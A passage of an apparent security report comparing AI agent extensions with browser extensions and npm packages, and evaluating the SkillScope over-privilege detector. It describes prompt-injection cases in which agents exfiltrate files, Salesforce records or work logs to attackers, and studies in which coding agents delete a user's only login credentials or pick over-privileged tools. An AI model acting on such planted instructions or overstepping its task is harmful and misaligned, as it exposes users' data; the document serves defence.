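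The same list's entry for excessive permissions, MCP-05, covers tools that request broader access than they require. Shen and colleagues class it as an access control problem, but they put the chaining of individually harmless tools in a different category, with prompt injection. The separation is useful because the two faults need different remedies. Limiting each token to the access its task requires would address MCP-05. But if the developer's work requires both reading private code and commenting on public projects, her three extensions could all stay within those limits and still make theft possible in combination.

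Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has tried to measure how often the parts occur together. Its 2026 analysis checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight categories of risky capability, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data in the same set of tools. In one of Noma's examples, ContextCrush, a coding agent fetches poisoned documentation, reads local files and copies them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. In another, ForcedLeak, the agent sends out Salesforce records in an image URL, much as the developer's web tool could.

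Noma has a commercial interest in finding that agents are dangerous, and a sample of popular extensions may not represent the rest. Its "half" is also a share of the servers that can communicate externally, not of all MCP servers. And a server can have all three capabilities without being exploitable, for instance if its token grants narrow permissions or the user has disabled some of its tools. On the other hand, the figure counts only servers that have all three capabilities on their own. It would exclude both a read-only mail server and a web tool, although a session that uses both could send data from the user's inbox to any site on the internet.

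## Browser extensions and npm packages as comparisons

Security writers often compare agent extensions with browser extensions and npm packages. A browser extension adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking, and an npm package is JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. Both comparisons are partly right. Agent extensions spread in much the same way as browser extensions and npm packages, and a script in a skill has about the same access to a laptop as an npm package. But Chrome enforces a list of permissions for each browser extension, and skills have no equivalent. Browser extensions and npm packages also don't need a language model to interpret their contents.

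### How Chrome limits browser extensions

Browser extensions once had the kind of access that a skill's script has today. Around 2010, a Firefox extension ran with the user's full privileges, so it could read and write any of the user's files and start other programs. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 (88%) needed less than this. They were mainly worried about bugs in extensions written by honest developers, which a malicious website could exploit to take over an extension's privileges. They proposed giving each extension only the privileges it needs, dividing its code into parts with different privileges, and isolating it from the websites it works on. Google adopted the design for Chrome.

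Every Chrome extension must include a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it uses. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) explains how these permissions work. Some give an extension access to a group of browser functions, such as those for reading cookies or intercepting web requests. A host permission limits those functions to particular sites. For example, an extension with the cookies permission and a host permission for google.com can read Google's cookies but not a bank's. The manifest can also name content scripts, which run inside the pages of sites listed in the manifest. Chrome warns the user about the more powerful permissions before installation and refuses any call the manifest does not cover.

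Chrome also isolates extensions from one another. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, describes "isolated worlds", which let two scripts change the same web page and see each other's changes but not exchange references to JavaScript objects. This prevents one script from leaking its privileges to the other by accident. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), a paper on password theft in browsers, adds that a malicious extension cannot directly read another extension's data and needs at least one of a few specific permissions to steal passwords.

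*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) later tested the design by reviewing 100 Chrome extensions, and found vulnerabilities in 40. An attacker who exploited a vulnerability gained only the permissions the extension already held, so the design limited the damage, but how much it did so depended on the permissions each developer had requested.

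### Why developers ask for too much

The best-known early measurement of excess permissions comes from phones. As in Chrome, an Android app declared its permissions, and the user saw them at installation and could cancel. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built Stowaway to compare the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. They first ran automated tests on Android 2.2 to learn which permissions each system function required. The official documentation listed these requirements for 78 functions, and the tests found them for 1,259. Stowaway then searched an app's compiled code for calls to protected functions and worked out the largest set of permissions the app might need.

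About a third of the 940 apps in the study requested at least one permission they did not need. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers checked 40 apps by hand and found that three of the 42 permissions Stowaway had flagged in them as unnecessary were needed, so the tool's errors are unlikely to explain much of the result.

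Felt and colleagues attribute many of the extra permissions to confusion. Developers mixed up permissions with similar names, copied wrong advice from message boards, or forgot to remove permissions they had added for testing. Some also misunderstood deputies, which are apps that perform an operation for another app. An app doesn't need the camera permission to ask the phone's camera app to take a picture, but 81% of the apps that requested the permission unnecessarily took pictures this way. Developers also had an incentive to request permissions early, because Android did not automatically update an app if the new version wanted more permissions.

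Enforcement helps explain why apps requested too many permissions more often than too few. An app that hadn't requested a permission it needed would fail when it tried to use it, so its developer would probably notice, but an app with unnecessary permissions worked normally.

Android could enforce permissions because it ran most of the checks in a separate system process. Felt and colleagues point out that an app could get around any check that ran inside its own process. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and similar agents lack this separation.

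### What enforced permissions miss

Chrome's permission system is designed on the assumption that developers are honest. To find malicious extensions, Kapravelos and colleagues built Hulk, which ran each extension in a monitored browser and tried to provoke it into misbehaving. Hulk's test pages created whatever the extension looked for, such as a password field, and Hulk also sent it simulated requests to a million popular sites.

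Hulk labelled 130 of 48,332 extensions as malicious (0.3%) and 4,712 as suspicious (9.7%). The suspicious label covered behaviour that could be harmless, such as loading code from another server, so those extensions were not necessarily hostile. The malicious count is probably too low, because Hulk could miss an extension that attacked only in certain countries or after the user signed in to a website.

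To the researchers' surprise, malicious and suspicious extensions requested much the same permissions as benign ones. Page Refresh, an extension for reloading tabs at intervals, requested only the permission to manage tabs. When a user visited any of 40 shopping sites, it redirected the tab so that its author would earn a commission on purchases. Broad requests were also common among ordinary extensions. Of the 18,313 that used host permissions, 7,319 asked for access to every site with an address beginning with http. A user can learn from a long list of permissions how much harm an extension could do, but little about whether its author intends any.

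Reviewing extensions before publication might fill that gap. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), a study of the Chrome Web Store's vetting, measured how long extensions stayed in the store before Google removed them. Malware stayed for a median of 282 days after the offending version was released. Across all types of violation, 59% of the removed extensions had stayed for more than a year. These figures show that even many months in a reviewed store are weak evidence that a browser extension is safe. They do not measure the share of malware that review catches, because they exclude submissions that Google rejected before publication and malware it has not yet found.

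### The Cyberhaven takeover

Chrome normally updates extensions automatically, so an attacker who takes over a trusted extension can send malicious code to its users. Kapravelos and colleagues cite reports from 2014 of people buying extensions for this purpose. In December 2024 an attacker took over the Chrome extension of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, by deceiving one of its employees.

According to Cyberhaven (2024), the attacker sent an email to the extension's public support address. The employee followed a link to a genuine Google consent page and approved a program called "Privacy Policy Extension", which let the attacker publish to the Chrome Web Store. The employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but no authentication prompt appeared. The attacker then added malicious code to a copy of the real extension and uploaded it as a new version,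 which passed the store's review.

Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*, reports that the malicious code was active for about 25 hours and affected only browsers that updated during that time. The code targeted users logged in to Facebook and took their access tokens, cookies and advertising-account details. Ting, the company's chief executive, writes that the attacker compromised the employee's credentials, but according to the technical analysis, the employee's Google credentials were safe. The technical account is more specific and better fits the use of a consent page, against which a strong password offers no protection.

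Cyberhaven removed the malicious version within an hour of detecting it and sent out a clean one through automatic updates. Turning off such updates would have protected users from the attack but delayed the repair for anyone already affected. According to a notice from ADGM (2025), Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, the wider campaign involved at least 36 extensions with about 2.6 million users in total. That figure counts everyone who used the extensions, many of whom may have lost nothing.

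### How npm packages reach a program

An npm package has no enforced list of permissions. Its code normally runs with the same access as the program that uses it, which on a developer's laptop is usually the developer's own access. Anyone can open an npm account and publish a package, generally without human review beforehand.

Installing a package also installs its transitive dependencies, the packages that its own dependencies need. Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Small World with High Risks* that a developer who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, who can publish new versions of them.

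A package can also include an install script, a command that npm can run during installation, so a developer may run the package author's code without ever using the package's functions. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm and colleagues (2020) gathered 174 malicious packages from npm and the equivalent registries for Python and Ruby, and found that more than half started their attack at installation. Most of the packages used typosquatting, meaning their names were so close to those of popular packages that a developer might type or choose them by mistake.

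An attacker can also take over a package that people already use. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a dependency with hidden code for stealing bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. Even developers who had chosen event-stream carefully received the malicious code through this dependency.

A lockfile gives some protection against this. Developers often accept a range of versions for a dependency, such as any 1.x release from 1.2 onwards, so two installations a week apart can install different code. The lockfile records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, and usually a hash of each package's contents. A later installation can fetch the same files or report that they have changed. This keeps a new malicious release out of an existing project until someone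 updates the lockfile, but it doesn't protect a developer who first installs the package while the malicious release is current.

### From an npm worm to a browser extension

The Shai-Hulud worm shows how these weaknesses can compound. *Explained* (Behnke, 2026) describes how the worm took over npm developers' accounts and inserted malicious code into legitimate projects. That code stole credentials from more developers, which let the worm spread without its operators choosing each new victim.

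Trust Wallet, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, says it was likely a victim of the npm worm's second wave in November 2025. According to its post-mortem, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the worm exposed secrets from the company's GitHub account. The attacker used them to obtain the source code of Trust Wallet's Chrome extension and a key for uploading new versions to the Chrome Web Store. The company required internal approval and a manual review for each release, but the key let the attacker upload a malicious version directly, which led to the theft of about $8.5 million.

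The case suggests that a publisher's own release checks offer little protection unless the store also requires them. Developers of agent extensions could be exposed in the same way, since many use npm packages and may keep their repository credentials on the computer where those packages run.

### What carries over to agent extensions

Some agent extensions rely on npm directly. When a plugin downloads its MCP server from npm, the server, like any other npm package, can have transitive dependencies and install scripts, and an attacker could steal its maintainer's account.

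Skills, like npm packages, are easy to publish. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues compare the skill marketplaces to npm and PyPI in their early years. They found that several hundred new skills were appearing each day by early February 2026, too many to review manually. Pandey and colleagues note that ClawHub, one of the marketplaces, documents no mandatory review before publication. The Chrome Web Store does review submissions, and even its weaker results came despite that review.

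With so little review, users may treat popularity as a sign of safety. The evidence for doing so is weak for both browser extensions and skills. One Chrome extension had 1.8 million users when Kapravelos and colleagues caught it replacing advertisements. Pandey and colleagues divided skills on the marketplace skillsmp into three bands by number of stars and found signs of malicious intent in 5.8% of the least popular band, 7.4% of the middle band and 6.6% of the most popular. On ClawHub, which counts downloads, they found that the rate fell from 4.6% in the lowest band to 2.0% in the highest, but they don't regard this as a clear trend.

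Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical problems in none of the 100 most-used skills on the marketplace skills.sh, compared with 13.4% of the skills on ClawHub. This seems to favour popularity as a sign of safety, though the difference could also come from how each marketplace is run. They also saw malicious skills with many downloads and warn that publishers can inflate the counts. More people may have looked at a very popular skill, which has some value but is much weaker evidence than a security check.

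Skill scripts and local MCP servers most resemble npm packages and the old Firefox extensions, because all of them inherit access at installation. Connectors are closer to Chrome extensions, because the service enforces the scope of a connector's token much as Chrome enforces a host permission. Both systems have the same weakness, because a developer can request a broad scope as easily as a broad host permission.

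Users of all three kinds of software also depend on updates from people they don't know. The Cyberhaven and event-stream attacks both reached users who had made a reasonable choice when they first installed the software. Among agent extensions, this dependence is greatest for remote MCP servers and least for skills that users copy into a folder, unless those skills fetch instructions or code from elsewhere.

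### Where the comparisons break down

Chrome's permission list works because the browser blocks anything outside it. A skill's allowed-tools field looks similar, but it removes approval prompts and doesn't restrict access. An understated declaration therefore breaks nothing, and the author has no practical reason to correct it. Pandey and colleagues found that when skill authors declare tools, they understate what their skills can do more often than they overstate it, whereas the usual error on Android is to overstate.

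Another difference is that a programming language has defined rules, so a given piece of code does the same thing whenever it receives the same inputs in the same environment. Stowaway could map each Android function to a permission because a call to that function always had the same basic effect, but nobody can make a similar map for English sentences.

Suppose a note-formatting skill tells the agent to back up the notes before changing them. One model might copy the folder elsewhere on the laptop. Another might upload the notes through a file-storage connector, if the user has one. If the user has just said the notes are confidential, a model might stop and ask. The skill's text is identical each time, but only the upload sends the notes to another company. A reviewer who tests the skill with one model and one request would learn little about what it does with other models and requests.

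Code can also be hard to analyse. Stowaway could not fully trace certain indirect calls in 12% of the 900 apps in its automated analysis, and more than 3,000 of the extensions in Hulk's sample fetched code from elsewhere or generated it at runtime. Analysts in those cases don't know which code will run, but they could work out its effects once they obtained it, whereas reading all of a skill's text may not tell them what the agent will do.

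Agent extensions can carry a kind of payload that neither browser extension stores nor npm had to handle, a harmful instruction in ordinary language. All 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The researchers, whose company Snyk makes a scanner for skills, argue that the injected text gets the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject. They add that prompt injection can sometimes cause harm without malicious code, so an attacker no longer needs to know how to program.

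Their figures are weaker evidence of how common such prose-only attacks are, because the researchers confirmed skills that their scanners had already flagged. An instruction that reads like ordinary advice is probably harder to flag than a program that steals passwords. Every confirmed skill contained malicious code, which could mean that attackers rarely rely on text alone or that the scanners miss the attacks that do.

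A skill can also direct tools that it does not contain. A browser extension can call only the functions that Chrome gives it. An npm package can start other programs on the laptop, but it cannot easily send mail through a connector whose token is stored on a company's server. A skill can send that mail with one sentence of instructions, because the agent already has access to the connector. A scan of the skill's folder would find no mail program, password or network address.

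The closest older parallel is Android's camera example, in which one app asks another to act for it. The receiving app can require the sender to hold a certain permission. A mail connector can't apply such a rule to a skill, because it receives only the agent's request. Even with a list of the loaded skills, a harness would have trouble determining which sentence led the model to make the request.

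### Which older defences still work

The table compares the three kinds of software on the properties that matter most for security. The column for browser extensions describes Chrome.

| Property | Browser extension | npm package | Agent extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Store review before release | Open, generally without prior review | Varies by marketplace, with little or no review in some |
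| Access | The functions and sites in its manifest | Whatever the user's account can reach | The user's account for local code, the token's scope for a connector, the agent's tools for a skill's text |
| Declared permissions | Required and enforced | None by default | Optional and not limiting for skills, enforced by the service for connectors |
| Separation from other add-ons | Separate scripts and data | Little or none within one program | Text shares one context, and local code usually shares one account |
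| Updates | Automatic, through the store | Any release in the accepted range, unless a lockfile fixes it | Differ by kind, and a remote server can change without notice |
| Meaning of contents | Fixed by the programming language | Fixed by the programming language | Fixed for code, dependent on the model and conversation for prose |
| Use of outside tools | Through permitted browser functions | Other programs that the account can start | Any tool the agent can call, including connectors |

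Defences that work on files transfer to agent extensions with little change. A hash can show that a skill's folder, whether it holds code or prose, hasn't changed since a reviewer examined it, though authors still seldom pin their skills' dependencies. Scanners built for npm can look for known malware in a skill's scripts. Marketplaces can require a second approval before a publisher releases a new version, which might have stopped the Trust Wallet upload. Users can refuse plugins with hooks, much as careful npm users turn off install scripts.

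To limit a skill with a permission list, as Chrome limits a browser extension, something outside the skill would have to enforce the list, and the list would have to cover the agent's other tools as well as the skill's own files. Android's rule of asking the user again when an update adds permissions would also need to change, because a new sentence in SKILL.md can lead an agent that previously only read mail to send it, without any change in permissions. Asking the user to approve every edit would be safer in principle, but people would probably soon approve edits without reading them.

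Store review has to change too, because a reviewer must consider what a model might do with the skill's text. Running the skill with several models and requests would help, but like Hulk, this testing could detect only the behaviour it triggered, and a skill's behaviour depends on more conditions than a browser extension's.

Some defences fail for skills written in prose. Stowaway's method of calculating the exact permissions a program needs doesn't work on instructions written in English. Malware signatures, which recognise known harmful files, are easy to avoid when an author can express the same instruction in countless ways. Chrome's separation between extensions is also hard to copy, because agents are often useful when they combine extensions. If a user asks an agent to turn her mail into formatted notes, the mail connector's results and the formatting skill's instructions go into the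 same context, where either can influence what the agent does next.

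## When a permission is more than the task needs

Because nobody can map English instructions to exact permissions, a reviewer judging whether an extension's access is excessive must first decide whether to compare it with the extension's description, everything the extension might be used for, or the user's current request. The same action can be excessive by one of these standards and acceptable by another.

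### Least privilege and three ways to measure excess

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege: every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also gives privileged programs fewer ways to interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces the original text for a university computer security course.

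The principle doesn't define "the job." This hardly matters for a program that does one thing, but an agent extension may do many things, and its user may want only one of them at a time. Suppose a note-formatting skill's description says it tidies all the notes in a folder. Its instructions also include an option to publish a note to a company wiki, which the description doesn't mention. A user asks it to tidy one note.

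| Access | Judged by the description | Judged by every supported use | Judged by the present request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the named note | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Change other notes in the folder | Needed | Needed | Excess |
| Send a note to the wiki | Excess | Needed | Excess |

The description is the easiest standard to apply, because a marketplace can compare it with the skill's contents before installation. But the skill's author writes the description, and a vague one can make almost any action look expected. Judging permissions by every supported use is even more lenient, since one rarely used option can justify permanent access. This standard is most useful as an upper limit on what an extension should be able to do.

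Recent work on agents tends to favour judging permissions against the current request, which is closest to what the user has agreed to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent to the minimum necessary for its current task and context, and adjusting the limit as the task changes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines excess as authority beyond the "reasonably sufficient minimum" for the requested task.

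This standard is also the hardest to apply, because the limit changes with every request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an attack that a token with read-only access to one code repository would have prevented. The user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A system that estimates the limit for each request can set it too low for the task to succeed or too high to give much protection.

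### SkillScope's definition

Wu and colleagues turn the present-request standard into a test for individual actions, which their tool SkillScope applies to skills. Let σ be a skill, *p* the user's request, and *a* an action the agent takes while using the skill to carry out the request. The test covers only sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. A sensitive action is over-privileged if

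¬Auth(*a*, *p*) ∨ Unnec(σ, *a*, *p*)

In words, either the request does not authorise the action, or the task succeeds without it. Auth covers the details of the action as well as its type, including where the data comes from, where it goes and what side effects follow. Unnec compares the original run with a second run from which the action has gone:

Unnec(σ, *a*, *p*) = CorePres ∧ GoalSat

CorePres holds if the second run keeps the main steps and outside effects that the request calls for. GoalSat holds if the second run's result still meets the user's goal. The outputs of the two runs can differ in wording.

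An earlier version of the paper used only a necessity test, which a skill's author could pass by making the task depend on the excess action. For example, a note formatter might send each note to the skill author's server and format it there. The upload then counts as necessary because the formatting fails without it. But a request to tidy a note doesn't obviously authorise sending it to a stranger, so the authorisation test can catch a case that the necessity test misses.

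### One repository skill under two requests

Wu and colleagues illustrate the definition with repo-assistant, a skill that analyses code repositories. It collects files from the user's machine as context, reads traces of recent commands, and sends its report to a configured address.

In the first request, the user asks for an analysis with the necessary context and asks the agent to synchronise the report. The user has therefore authorised sending the report, and the agent can't complete the request without doing so. In the second, the user asks only for an inspection of recent changes and a local summary of risky commits. Sending the report is now neither authorised nor necessary, because the user asked for a local summary and the agent can produce one without sending anything. The agent also doesn't need to read recent commands or environment files, which may contain secret keys.

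The context files are harder to judge than the report, even under the first request. Wu and colleagues count collecting local context as part of that task. But "necessary context" could include a project's settings without the passwords stored beside them, and an analysis of commits would probably be just as good without the passwords. A judge who looked at each file separately might decide differently from one who treated collecting them all as a single action.

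### The deep-work report

Their second example, deep-work, is a skill that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. To show the user a chart of the last seven days, the agent only needs to read the local records. According to Wu and colleagues, the skill also has the agent send the report to a Telegram recipient and collect host identifiers, network settings and command history to send out.

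skills.sh's *Deepwork Tracker*, a marketplace listing that appears to be for the same skill, supports part of this account. When a user asks for the chart, its instructions tell the agent to produce the seven-day report and always send it to one fixed Telegram account. Acknowledging this in the user's own chat is optional. The instructions don't mention host identifiers, network settings or command history. Those could come from the skill's program, which is stored elsewhere, or from another version, so the Telegram message is the better-supported half of the example.

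The three standards give different results for that message. The description in another catalogue's copy, *deepwork-tracker skill*, says the chart is for sharing and gives Telegram as an example, so a Telegram message is unsurprising under the first standard. The message is also needed if the standard is every use the skill supports. But the user's request was to see the chart, which doesn't authorise the message or require it.

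A strict reader of the description might still object to the fixed recipient, as an audit on skills.sh does. It finds that a message to a set third party goes beyond a general purpose of sharing, and it labels the instruction malicious. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *deepwork-tracker* (2026) also fails a copy of the skill, partly because of the mandatory message. Malice is hard to establish from the text, because the author may have written the skill for one person's agent and published it with that person's account still in it. Wu and colleagues' test doesn't require deciding whether the author was malicious, since anyone else who installs the skill sends their work records to a stranger either way.

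The listing also tells the agent to download the skill's program from a public repository if it is missing, and then run it. Gen Agent Trust Hub rates this as high risk. But the user can't see the chart without the program, so the download would pass the necessity test, and a judge might well find that the request authorises it. An action that stays within the limits of a task can therefore still be dangerous.

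### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose a note formatter copies each note to a backup folder before changing it and keeps a log of its changes. The backup and the log are both lasting changes to the user's files. If the formatting goes well, the result is just as good without them, so both are over-privileged by the definition. But the backup is useful only when a run goes wrong, so comparing two successful runs can't show its value.

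Even with the user's general approval, an action is over-privileged if the task succeeds without it, because the definition uses "or". If the user asks for a backup in the request, the backup becomes part of the goal and is no longer over-privileged, but few people would think to ask. A better version of the test might count the user's standing preferences as part of every request. The "reasonably sufficient minimum" in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* also leaves more room for sensible precautions, but it is a less exact rule.

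The authorisation test is harder to apply when a request is vague. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies how coding agents behave when an ordinary request doesn't state its limits. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are clearly rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents compared in the study deleted the login details.

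Qu and colleagues then tested the effect of wording by giving Claude Code pairs of requests that were identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. The agent went out of scope in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. The user's wishes were presumably the same in each pair, so only the amount the agent had to infer changed. A judge deciding whether an action was authorised has to make the same inference.

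One answer, based on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, is to refuse any access that the request does not permit. They argue that people soon notice a wrongful refusal but may not notice wrongful access. However, an agent that followed this rule might have to ask the user for permission at almost every step, and in Anthropic's tester study most people approved a dangerous command when asked. A strict default would probably work best for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a file to someone.

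Wu and colleagues' definition doesn't cover access that an extension holds but doesn't use. A mail connector that could send messages but only reads them is not over-privileged under this definition, because it has taken no excess action. Neither is a formatting script that could read login keys but changes only the named note. The definition therefore covers only part of the risk that led Saltzer and Schroeder to propose least privilege. After the Drift theft, for instance, the damage depended on what the tokens allowed, not on how Drift had used them.

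Counts based on this definition are therefore not comparable with the Android figures, which covered permissions rather than actions. A skill may inherit more access than it needs but never do anything that SkillScope would flag.

### How SkillScope tests a skill

SkillScope applies the definition in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the skill. Each action is a node that records the operation, its object, and whether it comes from the instructions or from code, such as (instruction, send, report). Links show the order of actions, the movement of data, and the points where an instruction starts a script and gets its results. A language model helps to parse the instructions, and conventional program analysis handles the scripts.
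2. It looks for candidate actions. A language model compares each action with a profile of the skill's declared purpose and drops those that fit. It keeps any action that could be acceptable under one request and excessive under another.
3. It generates tasks. For every path through the graph that reaches a candidate, a language model writes a request that should lead the agent along it. If the task needs a file or repository, SkillScope creates a small artificial one.
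4. It runs the task in an isolated environment and records what the agent does. A language model then judges whether the request authorised the candidate action.
5. It replays the task without the action. SkillScope deletes an instruction outright, but it may instead disable a piece of code so that the rest of the script still works. The judge compares the two runs to decide whether the action was necessary.
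6. It rewrites the skill so that a confirmed excess action sits behind a condition.

For deep-work, the condition is that the user explicitly asks the agent to send or synchronise the report to Telegram. SkillScope derives this condition by grouping the generated tasks by whether they justified the action, then writes it into SKILL.md in ordinary language. If the excess action is inside a script, a language model splits the script into parts, and the agent chooses which part to run.

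### Detection results and errors

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 skills, half of which human annotators had labelled over-privileged. Two annotators examined each skill, and a third reviewed their disagreements. SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 benign ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of over-privileged skills found, was 94.53%.

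SkillScope was compared with six existing skill scanners and with versions of itself that had one part replaced. The table includes MalSkills, the best of the six scanners.

| Method | Over-privileged skills found, of 100 | Benign skills flagged, of 100 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | 95 | 6 | 94.53% |
| Tasks written without the graph | 76 | 9 | 82.16% |
| Judgement from reading, without replay | 82 | 25 | 79.22% |
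| Direct reading of the skill in place of the graph | 73 | 25 | 73.74% |
| MalSkills | 86 | 12 | 86.87% |

The comparison with other scanners is somewhat unfair to them. They mainly look for malicious skills, so a scanner could correctly pass a harmless skill and still lose a point because one of the skill's actions was unnecessary. The tests that replaced parts of the method are better evidence for it, because every version was meant to answer the same question. Replay seems especially useful for avoiding false alarms, which rose from 6 to 25 when a model judged necessity just by reading.

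Wu and colleagues then ran SkillScope on the 68,312 skills left from their crawl. It found at least one candidate action in 8,328 of them and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. The over-privilege involved instructions in 5,541 skills and code in 1,498, with 449 skills counted in both groups. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 7,039, which counts those 449 twice. The instruction and code counts didn't change when the team added the authorisation test, so the published figures don't show how many cases that test contributes.

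A skill counts toward the 9.6% if at least one generated request led it to take at least one excess action. The figure does not measure a user's chance of encountering such an action, because SkillScope wrote its requests to reach suspicious actions and real users may seldom ask for those things. But it may have missed some over-privileged skills, because it did not test those in which the first screening found no candidates.

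False alarms could also inflate the total. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of benign skills in the marketplaces, as it did in the labelled set, roughly 3,900 of the 6,590 would be mistakes, because benign skills are much more common there. A later manual audit suggests far fewer mistakes. Reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed with 282, or 94.16% after weighting, which implies about 6,200 real cases.

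These two estimates are far apart. The labelled set deliberately covered skills that use files, networks and commands, so its benign skills may have been easier than most to mistake for over-privileged ones, and six errors in 100 gives only a rough estimate. The audit is more direct, but its reviewers saw SkillScope's explanation for each case, which may have inclined them to agree. The true total is probably nearer to the audit's figure, though an audit by people who hadn't seen the explanations would be more convincing.

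### The reliability of the judges

The score for whole skills doesn't reflect all of the judges' mistakes, because one confirmed excess action is enough for a skill to be counted correctly, even if SkillScope misjudges several others. Across 737 action-request pairs, the default judge, GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged 33 of the 230 acceptable pairs (14%) and missed 35 of the 507 excessive ones (7%).

Other models applied different thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 70 of the acceptable pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged only 23, but missed 65 of the excessive ones. A marketplace that switched to a different judge model could therefore accept a different set of skills, even if the skills themselves were the same.

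SkillScope requires its judges to give reasons and cite specific evidence, and an automatic check sends back incomplete or inconsistent answers. This should reduce invented facts, but a judge can cite the right line of a request and still misread what the user meant. People also find these boundaries hard to judge. When Qu and colleagues had 50 of their samples labelled again, agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

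When Wu and colleagues' annotators could not decide whether a pair was over-privileged, they labeled it as not over-privileged. This rule is cautious about accusing a skill, but it makes the labels least informative for the vague requests that most need a judge. Agents also vary from run to run, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so a difference between the original run and the replay may not be caused by the missing action.

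### A condition the model has to follow

Wu and colleagues tested the rewriting step on the 95 over-privileged skills that SkillScope found. Instances of an excess action under a particular request fell by 88.56%, from 472 to 54, and 13 skills still showed some excess. The 472 excludes 35 instances that the judge missed. If rewriting removed none of those, the reduction would be 418 out of 507, or about 82%.

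The rewritten skills still completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test. When the researchers deleted the excess actions instead, only 144 of those tasks succeeded. This is good evidence for judging access by each request, because many of the deleted actions were needed for some tasks. The conditions may work less well in ordinary use, because SkillScope derived them from its generated tasks and the evaluation appears to use much the same tasks.

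The rewritten skills also worked in the commercial agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, where between 27 and 38 of the original 279 excess actions remained, depending on the agent. However, the count of 279 came from the earlier tests, and the researchers did not measure a new baseline for each product. If an agent would have refused some of those actions even with the original skills, the comparison overstates the effect of the rewriting.

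Most of the protection is a condition written in SKILL.md, which the agent's model has to read, compare with the request and follow. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to conditions that the model missed among the surrounding instructions, and others to scripts that SkillScope had not separated cleanly. This protection falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, under which the system should check every access to every object. A script that has been split up still runs with the user's full access, and nothing outside the model stops the agent from running the wrong part.

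Models don't reliably choose the narrower option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that choose among skills, finds the same tendency across model families under ordinary conditions without an attacker. Some excess privilege therefore comes from the model, and rewriting the skill may not remove it.

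*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies a more general instruction in the agent's standing prompt, which tells it to prefer tools with fewer privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up. It also proposes training models to use greater privilege only as a last resort. Training might be more reliable than a sentence in a long file, but the model would still make the decision.

The harness can make a large difference even with the same model. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. The lowest rates were in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. SkillScope's conditions could serve as a draft of the rules a harness should enforce, if someone can translate them from English into checks on files, addresses and commands. That is fairly easy for "send only to this address" and much harder for "collect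 only the necessary context".

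## What skills declare and what they can do

A harness that enforced such rules would need a reliable list of what each skill uses. The allowed-tools field rarely provides one, because most authors leave it out and few of the existing lists are accurate. To learn what a skill can do, a reviewer has to read its files or run it.

### Declaration, capability, behaviour and intent

Suppose a note-formatting skill lists only the file-reading tool but includes a script that rewrites notes and sends any over ten pages to an online conversion service. A reviewer tests the skill on a note too short to be sent. The reviewer could ask four questions about the skill, each with a different answer.

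| Quantity | Question | Answer for this skill |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What does the author state that it uses? | File reading |
| Capability footprint | What do its contents show it could bring about? | Reading and writing files, running a script, sending data out |
| Observed behaviour | What did it do in this run? | Read and rewrote one note |
| Intent | Did the author mean harm? | No |

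A scanner that looks only for malice would correctly pass this skill. The test would miss the upload because it used a short note, and the skill uploads only long ones. A user with confidential notes would find out about the uploads only if someone read the script.

### What allowed-tools does

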